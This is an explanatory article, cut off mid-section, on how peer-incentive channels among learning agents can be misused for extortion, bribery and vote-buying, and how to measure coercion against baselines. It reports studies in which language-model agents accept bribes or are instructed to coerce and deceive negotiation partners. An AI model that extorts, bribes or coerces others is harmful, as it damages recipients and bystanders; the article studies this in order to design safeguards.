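# Restricting peer-incentive channels so that learning agents cannot use them to coerce

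## What peer-incentive channels are and how they can be misused

A peer-incentive channel is a built-in way for one artificial agent, the giver, to directly change the reward of another, the recipient, through a payment, a gift or a fine. Researchers add these channels to systems of several learning agents because agents that each pursue their own reward often settle into behavior that leaves them all worse off. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) call this approach peer incentivization, define it to include penalties as well as rewards, and describe it as a popular route to cooperation. But an agent that can reward a neighbor for helping can often use the same power to extort or bribe it.

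### Agents, rewards and social dilemmas

A reinforcement learning agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. Policy gradient, a common training method, changes the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more probable.

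The standard model of several agents sharing an environment is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that each agent's learning changes the world the others are learning about. It adds that training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to give good results for the group when interests conflict. Environment actions are ordinary moves in the shared world, such as harvesting, blocking or striking, as opposed to payments and fines.

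Two ideas from game theory describe what goes wrong. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a social dilemma, each agent does best by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
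|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though its total payoff is −4 and mutual cooperation would give −2. Altmann and colleagues separate the incentive to defect into greed (getting 0 instead of −1 when the other player cooperates) and fear (getting −2 instead of −3 when the other player defects).

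Agents built on language models have the same problem. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas and found that all of them defected throughout when they played once with no added mechanism. Of the four remedies the team compared, the two that worked best were a third party to which players could delegate their moves and a contract under which players pay each other according to what each one does. The contract's success is a good reason to want a channel for payments.

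### How Learning to Incentivize Others works

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Altmann and colleagues still used LIO as a baseline in 2026.

Yang and colleagues expected the obvious design for a channel, giving each agent an extra action called "send a reward", to fail. An ordinary learner credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode (one complete run of the game), but a gift changes the recipient's behavior only after many episodes of learning. The giver therefore counts the reward it gave away but not any later benefit.

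LIO instead splits each agent into two parts. A policy chooses the agent's environment actions. A separate neural network, the incentive function, takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of them. Each reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, $R_{\max}$, so a LIO agent can reward other agents but cannot penalize them. Yang and colleagues set the maximum at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and at 2 in their other two games, so that a reward could outweigh anything an agent loses by cooperating.

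One giver, A, has an incentive function with parameters $\eta$, and one recipient, B, has a policy with parameters $\theta$. One round of training runs as follows.

1. The agents play an episode. At each step B receives its environment reward plus A's incentive:
$$r_B = r_B^{\text{env}} + r_\eta(o_A, a_B)$$
where $o_A$ is A's observation and $a_B$ is B's action.
2. B updates its policy by policy gradient on that total, with learning rate $\beta$:
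$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_B\Big]$$
where $\gamma$ is the discount. B's learning rule treats the incentive like any other reward, and B has no means of refusing it.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. A changes $\eta$ so as to raise its own environment return in that second episode, $J_A$, minus a cost for the incentives it gave in the first:
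$$\max_\eta\; J_A - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\,|r_\eta|$$

The fourth step depends on the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\eta J_A = (\nabla_\eta \hat\theta)^{T}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta} J_A$$

The first factor measures how a small change in the incentive would have altered B's learning step. The second measures how a change in B's policy alters A's return. To compute the product, A needs either access to B's learning process or a model of it. Yang and colleagues also ran a decentralized version, in which each agent estimates the others' policies from observed actions. This version solved their Escape Room game more slowly. The cost, weighted by $\alpha$, enters only the objective for A's incentive function, not the reward that A's policy maximizes.

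Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, A gives B an incentive $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. B's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$, where the 1 is what B gains by defecting. A is better off by 2 when B cooperates, so A's update raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$ by equal amounts until B does better by cooperating. The same holds with the roles reversed, and Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. Their proof leaves out the cost term, and they also set $\alpha$ to zero in the matching experiment.

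A's objective does not include B's welfare, which matters to A only because it influences B's policy. In the proof, $\eta_D$ could be negative, making it a fine for defecting. Only the output range that the designers chose for the network prevents negative values.

### What LIO achieved, and what its authors left open

Yang and colleagues designed a small game, Escape Room, to isolate the problem. Each of N agents can stay at the start, go to a lever or go to a door, which opens only if M agents pull the lever. Pulling the lever or walking to a closed door carries a penalty of 1, while leaving through the open door earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each agent therefore does better if others pull the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. Over 20 runs of each version, groups of LIO agents came close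 to these totals. Ordinary policy-gradient learners either stayed put or walked to the closed door, and their totals were negative. Learners with an added "send a reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs, roughly as Yang and colleagues had predicted.

The larger test was Cleanup, an established benchmark in which agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river, and they stop growing once it reaches a certain level. An agent can clear waste only by standing at the river, away from the apples, so it collects none while its cleaning helps the others collect more. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. With two LIO agents, one learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their joint reward approached that of a centrally trained system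 that optimized the total directly. Ordinary learners cleaned too, but then competed for the apples.

Yang and colleagues also tested the harvester's incentive function with scripted partners. For most of the first 35,000 episodes, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses as well, probably because the real partner no longer missed, so the network was no longer trained on examples of misses. A learned incentive function can drift in this way even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

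Altmann and colleagues later found a more basic weakness in LIO. Multiplying the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by a constant doesn't change the strategic problem, but cooperation under LIO broke down when they did this because LIO learns incentives of an absolute size.

Yang and colleagues wrote in their broader impact statement that how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others remained an open question. Their own experiments contain a hint of this problem. In a two-player Escape Room, a recipient without an incentive function ended with a lower average reward than it would have had by staying put.

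*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes how a giver can reward a recipient until the recipient's policy has settled, then stop and keep the benefit. Giving incentives reduces the giver's own reward, so it learns to give as little as the recipient's behavior allows. Chelărescu considers a recipient exploited if its environment reward and incentives together come to less than it would have earned by ignoring the incentives from the start. *Deception in Social Learning*, a review by the same author (Chelărescu, 2021), gives a hypothetical case from Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only if agents leave enough of them unpicked. An agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself, so recipients can be harmed by rewards as well as by penalties.

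### The cleaning example

A simpler game based on Cleanup makes the different kinds of misuse easy to compare. Agent A harvests. Agent B, the worker, stands at the river and can idle, clean the waste, or dump it where it harms C. C is a bystander, meaning an agent or person outside the exchange whose payoff the exchange affects.

| B's action | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
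| Clean | +5 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Dump | +5 | −1 | −6 | −2 |

A may also strike B, in which case A loses 1 and B loses 4. Striking is an environment action, so A could try to use it to extort cleaning from B even without a channel. Yang and colleagues ruled this out in their Cleanup experiments by disabling a beam that agents can use to knock each other out of play.

This example ignores the strike at first. Without a channel, B idles because both kinds of work would reduce its payoff, and everyone gets 0. These payoffs are the no-channel baseline. With an unrestricted channel, A can pay or fine B as it likes.

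| A's use of the channel | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2.5 for Clean | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Fines B 3 unless it cleans | 5 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Pays just over 1 for Dump | just under 4 | just over 0 | −6 | −2 |

The payment for cleaning is an offer, a conditional proposal that leaves the recipient no worse off than the baseline if it refuses. If B refuses the 2.5 and stays idle, it still gets its baseline payoff of 0. A and B both gain from the deal, and C loses nothing. The cooperation gain, the increase in total payoff over the baseline that incentives make possible, is 3.

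Facing the fine, B gets −3 if it refuses to clean, or −4 if it dumps, so it cleans and takes −2. A gets its 5 by threatening B with the fine, which makes this extortion. B would have been better off without the channel.

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien built a peer-incentive channel that consists entirely of fines, which the agent imposing them collects. Their learners reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma after about 500 steps, and an agent that learned to fine could earn more than one that never did. Fines were not restricted to bad behavior, so an agent could also fine its partner for cooperating.

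The payment for dumping is a bribe, meaning a payment for an act that wrongs or harms a bystander, or that breaches a duty the recipient holds. A and B both gain, and C bears the loss. A also prefers bribing B to dump over paying it to clean. B will clean for anything over 2, which leaves A with just under 3 at best, and it will dump for anything over 1, which leaves A with just under 4. LIO's objective also favors the bribe, because A's environment return is 5 in either case and the cost term favors the act that requires the smaller incentive.

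*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports something very like bribery among language models. Groups of five agents contributed to a shared pool for 15 rounds under a leader who could fine members, and members could send the leader money. When the leader was GPT-5.6 Luna, told to prioritize group earnings, free riders who offered money were fined 0.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for those who offered nothing. When the instructions mentioned only the leader's own payoff, the averages were 1.8 and 7.7. Members chose whether to offer money, so this correlation doesn't show that the offers reduced the fines. However, letting members pay the leader privately did cut the Luna groups' earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 percent. Members running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered the leader anything, so the amount of bribery seems to depend heavily on which agents use the channel.

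When A cares only about its own reward, it will fine B if it can. If it cannot fine B, it will pay for dumping. It will pay for cleaning, the use that justifies having a channel, only if it can do neither.

Total payoff, the usual measure of success in this literature, is 3 whether A pays for cleaning or extorts it, so it does not distinguish the two. A payment cancels out of the sum because the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, as Baltaji and Varshney show for their own game. An imposed fine may change the total. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) treats punishment as a double loss when the punisher gives up payoff to inflict it and nobody collects. But B gives in, so A never imposes the fine, and the successful extortion does not show up in the total.

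The bribe does lower the total, to −2, but only if the designer counts C. A designer who adds up only the rewards of A and B gets 4 for dumping and 3 for cleaning, and would conclude that the bribe was the better outcome. Du and colleagues mention another measure of the collective good, the payoff of the worst-off agent. This is −2 under the fine and −6 under the bribe, which is an improvement on the total, but it scores both the honest payment and idling at 0.

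### What the designer has to decide

Someone who builds or evaluates a channel therefore has several choices to make, and each restriction that reduces coercion may also reduce the gains from cooperation.

- How to measure coercion, given that total payoff can miss it.
- Whether agents may fine each other or only pay.
- Whether the giver funds an incentive out of its own reward or creates it at no cost to itself.
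- How large an incentive may be, for a single payment and over a whole episode.
- Which acts a payment may depend on, and in particular whether A may pay for something that harms C.
- Who must consent: B alone, or C as well.
- Who holds the money between A's promise and B's work, so that A cannot stop paying once B's behavior has settled.
- How to check that coercion has not simply moved out of the channel and into environment actions, such as A's option to strike.

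## Measuring coercion against a world without the channel

Total payoff is the same whether A pays for cleaning or extorts it, so a measure of coercion has to follow each recipient separately. Let $V_j$ be the value agent j can expect: the discounted sum of its rewards, including incentives it receives, minus any fines or payments it makes. The channel's effect on j is then

$$D_j = V_j(\text{with channel}) - V_j(\text{without channel})$$

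A simple test for coercion has two parts: $D_j$ is negative, and the giver gains from the change in j's behavior.

In the cleaning example, the fine gives $D_B = -2$ while A gains 5, so it meets both parts of the test. The payment of 2.5 gives $D_B = 0.5$, so it is not coercive. The bribe for dumping also leaves $D_B$ just above 0, so it is not coercive under this test, and harm to bystanders needs a separate rule.

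The second part of the test excludes losses that benefit nobody, such as a training run that goes badly for everyone. It also excludes failed threats. If B stays idle and takes the fine of 3, $D_B$ is −3 but A gets no cleaning. A designer should therefore report $D_j$ and the giver's gain along with the test result.

$D_j$ can also miss a threat. Suppose A fines B 3 for idling and pays it 2.1 for cleaning. B cleans and ends with 0.1, slightly above its baseline, although refusing would have cost it 3. Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what happens if the recipient refuses, so a second quantity is useful:

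$$R_j = V_j(\text{with channel, } j \text{ refuses}) - V_j(\text{without channel})$$

For the plain payment $R_B$ is 0, and for any proposal backed by the fine it is −3.

### Four ways to build the baseline

"Without the channel" can mean at least four things. Setting aside A's option to strike for now, they lead to different answers even in this small example.

| Baseline | What it costs | $D_B$, fine | $D_B$, payment |
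|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the channel off, policies frozen | A few evaluation episodes | 0 | +2.5 |
| Retrain all agents without the channel | A second set of training runs | −2 | +0.5 |
| Remove the giver and retrain | More training runs, and a game that works without the giver | −2 | +0.5 |
| Use what B is entitled to (here, to be left alone) | A decision about B's rights | −2 | +0.5 |

Freezing the policies is the least compute-intensive method and the most misleading. B learned to clean under the threat of a fine, and its frozen policy keeps cleaning after the threat is removed. B gets −2 either way, so the comparison misses the extortion, because A never had to impose the fine. In the payment case, the frozen B keeps cleaning after the payment is removed, so the channel appears to be worth 2.5 to B, five times the real benefit. As long as the policies do not take incentives as an input,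 this comparison measures only the incentives the agents actually exchanged.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, formalize cause and effect among agents that choose their own strategies. They distinguish pre-policy interventions, which happen before the agents choose their policies and so allow them to adapt, from post-policy interventions, which happen afterwards. Retraining the agents without the channel is a pre-policy intervention, while switching the channel off and keeping their policies frozen is a post-policy one. The pre-policy comparison is the relevant one because coercion works by changing what the recipient chooses to do.

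*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) covers intermediate cases by extending the framework to interventions that only some of the agents can see. For example, a designer could switch the channel off, freeze the giver and retrain only the recipient. This takes less compute than retraining every agent and shows how much of the recipient's behavior depended on the incentives, but it leaves out how the giver would have adapted.

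Removing the giver also removes its other effects on the recipient. If the giver helps the recipient in ordinary play, removing it lowers the baseline and can hide coercion. Some games cannot run with one fewer player, so the designer has to replace the giver with a scripted passive agent and justify the choice of script.

Retraining has its own difficulty because a game may have several equilibria. Suppose A can strike B after seeing what B has done. In one Nash equilibrium, A never strikes, B idles, and B gets 0. In another, A would strike B for anything except cleaning, so B cleans and gets −2. The fine lowers B's payoff by 2 relative to the first equilibrium, but not at all relative to the second. Hammond and colleagues handle this by asking whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. But training reaches only some equilibria, so even twenty runs that agree do not rule out others.

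The gap between freezing and retraining also appears in real results. Yang and colleagues ran an asymmetric version of Escape Room in which only the giver can leave through the door and only the recipient can pull the lever. The recipient loses 1 by moving and cannot earn anything from the environment. When both agents were ordinary policy-gradient learners, the recipient learned to stay put and got 0. When the giver was a LIO agent, the recipient pulled the lever, and its average reward was between −1 and 0 even counting the incentives. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives had to exceed 1 only early in training. By the time the incentives fell, the recipient was exploring too little to discover that staying put was better.

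With retraining as the baseline, $D_j$ is negative here, and the giver collects 10 at the door. With frozen policies as the baseline, the recipient would pull the lever for nothing and get about −1, so $D_j$ is positive and the channel appears to help the recipient. $R_j$ is 0, since a recipient that stayed put would lose nothing. The giver made no threat, so this is not extortion. But the recipient is worse off for the giver's benefit, and a designer has good reason to want the test to detect such cases.

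### Threats, offers and the moral baseline

Philosophers have argued about the right baseline since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. Slightly simplified by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's account is that P coerces Q out of an act when:

- P aims to keep Q from doing it.
- P tells Q, credibly, that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it.
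- Q does not do it, partly to avoid that consequence.

On this account a threat that fails is only attempted coercion, which matches the second part of the test above. Other philosophers classify coercion by what the coercer does, partly because whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the victim's mood that day.

Threats and offers have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The encyclopedia's test for telling them apart is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. Normally, someone who keeps their wallet comes to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. $R_j$ applies the same comparison to the case where the recipient refuses.

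Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every day regardless of how the slave behaves. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

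A peer-incentive channel can reproduce this case. Suppose A strikes B every round whatever B does, which leaves B with −4 a round. Once a channel exists, A stops striking as long as B gives it 2 a round, so B gets −2. $D_B$ is +2 against the retrained baseline, which makes protection money look like a benefit to its victim. $D_B$ is −2 if the baseline is instead a world without A, or one in which B has a right not to be struck.

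Nozick proposed that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, the baseline should be whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course, in which there are no beatings, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts demanding a disagreeable task as well. The addict prefers the usual course to the morally required one, in which the dealer supplies no drugs, so this is also a threat.

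Both parts of Nozick's solution have problems. Harry Frankfurt objected that if past practice sets the baseline, a shopkeeper who raises a price is threatening the customers. The same problem would arise for a channel if the designer compared each payment with earlier ones. An agent that had paid 2.5 for cleaning and then cut the payment to 2.1 would count as coercive, even though the cleaner would still be better off than without a channel. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should always matter. But on that view, an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay is coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

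Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* uses a moral baseline instead. A proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test handles the slave case directly. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* also argues for moral baselines, since they explain why threatening to fire a worker for refusing sex is coercive while threatening to fire one for neglecting the job is not.

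A moral baseline can also make a fine non-coercive when $D_j$ would count it as coercive. Suppose B earns 1 by dumping waste on A's apples, and A stops the dumping with a fine of 2. B loses 1 compared with the no-channel baseline and A gains, so the fine meets both parts of the test. If B had no right to dump the waste, Wertheimer's baseline would exclude that 1, and the fine would leave B no worse off than that baseline.

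The main objection to a moral baseline is that it settles the answer in advance. Zimmerman points out that people argue about whether low-wage work is coercive because they think coercion would be a reason to call it wrong. If we must decide what is wrong before we can identify coercion, finding coercion cannot add to the case that something is wrong. Similarly, if a designer lists entitlements and then measures violations of them, the result can be no better than the list. Kiener adds that a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot seems to be coercing them, even if the order is legitimate.

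Zimmerman's own solution keeps the expected course of events as the baseline but allows that an offer can coerce when the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a better situation that was feasible. In one case, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons them on an island and then offers them a bad job there. A second owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. The second owner may be exploiting the worker, but only the first is coercing them. Removing the giver leads to much the same result, since the worker would be at home without the kidnapper but still stranded without the second owner. Zimmerman was less sure about someone who takes back their stolen car and then offers it to the thief in return for a chore, a case that seems hard to judge without considering rights.

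In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) makes a more basic criticism, objecting to the whole tradition of treating coercion as pressure on someone's will through threats. Anderson instead defines coercion as the use of a large difference in power to limit what someone else can do. For a channel, this would mean examining what the giver can do to the recipient, as well as measuring what happened in a set of runs.

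According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. That seems right for channels too. Someone deciding whether to add a channel needs to know what it changes, so the retrained baseline should come first. Removing the giver is a necessary second check whenever agents can hurt each other through environment actions, because the retrained baseline already includes any aggression that happens without the channel. The designer needs entitlements mainly to decide which fines are justified, and should publish them before seeing any results.

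### Whether incentives count as income

Even after the baseline is chosen, $V_j$ depends on what counts as reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner that could receive incentives but not give them. The learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected. Their joint environment reward was close to −3, with 0 for the LIO agent and −3 for the learner.

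Mutual defection would have given each agent −2. Compared with that, the learner loses 1 in environment rewards and the LIO agent gains 2, which meets both parts of the test. The total rises from −4 to −3, so a designer who looked only at the total would count this as a gain in cooperation.

Counting incentives can reverse this result. If the learner receives $\eta_C$ each time it cooperates, its total reward per round is $-3 + \eta_C$, which exceeds −2 when $\eta_C > 1$. The earlier analysis of LIO implies that $\eta_C$ must be above 1 while the learner is being drawn into cooperation. At the maximum of 3, the learner would get 0, the same as the LIO agent. But the Escape Room result shows that a giver may later provide an incentive smaller than the reward the recipient loses through the behavior.

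Whether the learner was exploited therefore depends on whether the incentives are worth anything outside training. If they stand for money that the learner's owner can spend, the owner may have made a good deal. In this experiment, however, the LIO agent gave up nothing to send incentives, which existed only as numbers added to the learner's training signal. A delivery company's robot might likewise learn to give way to a competitor's robot in return for such numbers. The robot's training reward would go up, but the company would get late deliveries and no compensation. The safest practice is to report $D_j$ both with and without incentives. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the recipient loses whether or not incentives are counted.

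### An experiment with language models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to study language models in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They told one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with baseline runs without that instruction. In four of their five environments, they planned 100 runs per condition for each pair of models and each scenario. They reported 95 percent confidence intervals and used a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The models' weights stayed fixed, but language models adapt to their instructions and tools within a conversation, so rerunning them without those tools can substitute for retraining and takes less compute.

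In one environment, two assistants negotiated a meeting time as equals, and each could see only its own user's calendar. Each user's preferred slot clashed with one of the other user's commitments, and exactly one slot was acceptable to both. Smith and colleagues scored the influencing agent, A, at 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a slot that clashed with its user's commitment or for no deal. In the coercion runs, A also had tools that could make the other side worse off.

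| | Baseline | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| A's preferred slot | 2.7% | 53.5% |
| A slot acceptable to A | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| No deal | 0% | 44.7% |
| A's mean score | 0.511 | 0.544 |

A's average gain was only 0.033, because so many negotiations failed. Smith and colleagues reported scores only for A, but we can roughly estimate the other agent B's scores from the outcomes. A's preferred slot is bad for B, so B scores 0 on the same scale whether it gets that slot or there is no deal. B's mean score falls from about 0.49 to about 0.01, so $D_B$ is roughly −0.48, more than ten times the size of A's gain. A reader who saw only A's score would conclude that coercion had made little difference.

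The results also varied with the model under pressure. When B was Claude Sonnet 4.6, 83 percent of the coercion runs ended without a deal and A got its preferred slot in 13 percent. A's mean score was therefore about 0.15, far below its baseline. Both sides lost, so the two-part test would not count this as coercion. This is another reason to report $D_j$ whether or not the giver gains.

The coercion runs also differed from the baseline in other ways. Smith and colleagues told A not to concede and mistakenly limited these conversations to 8 messages instead of 12. Every negotiation that failed under coercion stopped at that limit. Some of the estimated loss to B may therefore come from the rule or the limit rather than the tools. In three other environments, where one agent had to approve another's requests, all three kinds of influence raised approval rates on average, and coercion raised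 them least.

Smith and colleagues also calculated each effect both over all runs with the instruction and over only the runs in which the agent followed it without breaking other rules. The second calculation shows what an attempt can achieve, but it compares groups that the researchers selected after seeing how the agents behaved. For a channel, the equivalent mistake would be to measure $D_j$ only in the runs where a giver used fines, which would leave out runs where the threat of a fine worked and the giver never had to impose one.

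### A measuring procedure

The following procedure uses the retrained baseline as its main comparison and the others as checks.

1. Write down what each agent is entitled to, how large a loss is tolerable, and whether incentives have value outside training.
2. Train one set of agents with the channel and another without it. Keep everything else the same, including exploration, episode length and the number of training steps.
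3. Repeat both with many random seeds. Treat each training run as one observation, however many episodes it contains, because all the episodes share the same learned policies.
4. Calculate $D_j$ for each recipient, with and without incentives, along with the giver's gain. Do this at several points in training, since a giver may pay well at first and stop later.
5. Give a confidence interval for every $D_j$, and plot the individual runs. If half of them end in one equilibrium and half in another, the average describes neither.
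6. Script the recipient to refuse and run it against the trained giver to estimate $R_j$.
7. Repeat the baseline with the giver removed or replaced by a passive agent. If the recipient does much better there, the giver may already have been coercing it through environment actions, and a separate substitution index is needed to follow any shift between the two.

With $n$ runs in each condition, an approximate interval for the third to fifth steps is

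$$\hat D_j \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_0^2}{n}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of j's value across runs with and without the channel, and $t$ is close to 2 unless $n$ is small. If both standard deviations are 1, five runs per condition give a margin of about ±1.5, twenty give ±0.64, and a hundred give ±0.28. Yang and colleagues used 20 runs in their small games and 5 in Cleanup. Five runs would be enough to detect the loss of 2 that the fine causes B, but not a loss of 0.5, which would take more than 30. With several recipients the intervals should be wider, to allow for the number of comparisons.

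Averaging by agent label can mislead when agents start out identical. In Cleanup, either agent may become the cleaner, so averaging over "agent 1" mixes cleaners with harvesters and can hide a loss that always falls on the cleaner. The designer can give the channel to only one agent, as in the asymmetric runs, or compare the worst-off agent in runs with the channel to the worst-off agent in runs without it. Selecting the worst-off agent only in runs with the channel would by itself make $D_j$ look negative.

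A recipient is being coerced, or at least exploited, if its whole interval for $D_j$ is below zero and the giver's whole interval is above zero. The channel should count as acceptable only if the lower end of every recipient's interval is above the tolerable loss set in the first step. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a few noisy runs will nearly always produce one.

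## Allowing only positive rewards

The simplest restriction on a peer-incentive channel is to require every incentive to be at least zero. Agents can then reward each other but not fine each other. LIO already works this way. In the cleaning example, A can no longer use a fine to extort cleaning from B, but A can still reward B for cleaning, so the cooperation gain of 3 remains available.

The rule guarantees only that, for any given combination of environment actions, a recipient gets at least as much as it would without the channel, apart from anything it chooses to pay out itself. But incentives are meant to change which actions agents take, and a recipient can lose from those changes even if every payment it receives is positive. The rule also still allows the payment for dumping, since the loss falls on C.

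### Withdrawing a payment the recipient depends on

Suppose B has an outside job worth 2 a round, which it cannot do while cleaning. A offers B 4.5 a round to clean. Cleaning costs B 2 a round, so B would net 2.5, and it accepts. Some rounds later the outside job is no longer available, and A cuts its offer to 2.1. B now nets 0.1 by cleaning or 0 by idling, so it keeps cleaning.

| | A | B | Total |
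|---|---|---|---|
| No channel, B does the outside job | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A pays 4.5, job still open | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A pays 2.1, job gone | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3 |

B now earns 1.9 less per round than in the no-channel baseline and A earns 2.9 more, so the arrangement meets both parts of the test for coercion. B loses more in three rounds at the lower rate than it gained in ten rounds at the higher rate.

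Chelărescu's giver stops paying once the recipient's policy has settled, so it relies on the recipient being slow to adapt. Here, A does not need B to be slow. B makes the best choice open to it in every round, and could have avoided the loss only by foreseeing the cut before it left the job. If the job lapses in every episode, B can learn over many episodes not to leave it, but B gets no second chance if the job lapses permanently.

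The refusal test can miss this problem. $R_B$ is 0 if B refuses from the first round, because it still has the job, but −2 if B starts refusing after the job has lapsed. A designer should therefore script refusals that begin at different times.

Banning all pay cuts would be too broad. It would forbid the earlier cut from 2.5 to 2.1, even though B had given up nothing to take that work, and it would discourage givers from paying well initially. A narrower rule would require A to fix the payment for a set period or give B enough notice to find other work.

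Withdrawing a payment can also serve as a punishment. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, point out that refusing to cooperate with someone in a repeated game is effectively a punishment, and that game theorists usually call it one. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, stress that withholding a reward saves the giver money, while imposing a fine costs the punisher money. Withdrawal is therefore the easier threat to carry out, although the giver may also lose the work it was paying for.

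### Paying only for decisive votes

A giver can also exploit how recipients affect each other. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider can buy a committee's decision at almost no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from others.

Suppose three voters decide by majority on a measure that would cost each of them 3. Without bribes, each does best to vote no. A buyer who wants the measure to pass promises each voter 4 if its yes vote is decisive and 0.1 for any other yes vote. A yes vote is decisive when exactly one of the other two voters also votes yes. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

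| The other two votes | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0.1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 1 |
| Both yes | −3 | −2.9 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the buyer pays 0.3 in total for a measure that costs the voters 9. One person deciding for the group would have required at least 3.

No payment is negative, yet $R_j$ is −3 for each voter, because the measure passes even if that voter refuses. Each voter who accepts makes refusing worse for the others. Dal Bó proves that the scheme works for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. The buyer can keep the offers secret, and the voters cannot protect themselves just by talking, because voting yes is best for each of them whatever the others do.

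A channel like LIO's allows such a scheme, since the reward for one agent can depend on what another did. This does not establish whether agents would learn the scheme in training.

Several changes make the committee more expensive to buy, and Dal Bó's analysis gives their price in this example:

- If the measure needs a unanimous vote, every yes vote is decisive when it passes. The buyer has to pay each voter more than 3, or more than 9 in total, so it will buy only measures worth more to it than they cost the voters.
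- If a payment can depend only on the recipient's own vote, or only on the committee's decision, the buyer has to pay two voters their full loss to be sure of winning, which comes to about 6.
- If each voter also loses 1 for voting yes, for example because it must answer to someone for its vote, the price is about 3.
- If voters can make binding contracts to reward each other for voting no, they can raise the price as far as their funds allow.

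Even the second of these leaves some risk. If the buyer promises 0.1 for any yes vote, all three voting yes is still a Nash equilibrium, since no voter can block the measure alone. One yes vote and two no votes is also an equilibrium, and learning agents could settle into either. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) study a related weakness in committees whose members' preferences are uncertain. A buyer who bribes more members than it needs makes each one less likely to be decisive, so each will accept a smaller bribe.

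Stopping incentives from depending on other recipients' actions would also have a drawback. In an Escape Room with two levers, a giver may have good reason to reward a pull only if someone else pulls as well. Under the restriction, the giver would also have to reward pulls that fail to open the door.

### Promises that the giver never has to pay

An agent can even harm another agent by promising to reward it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

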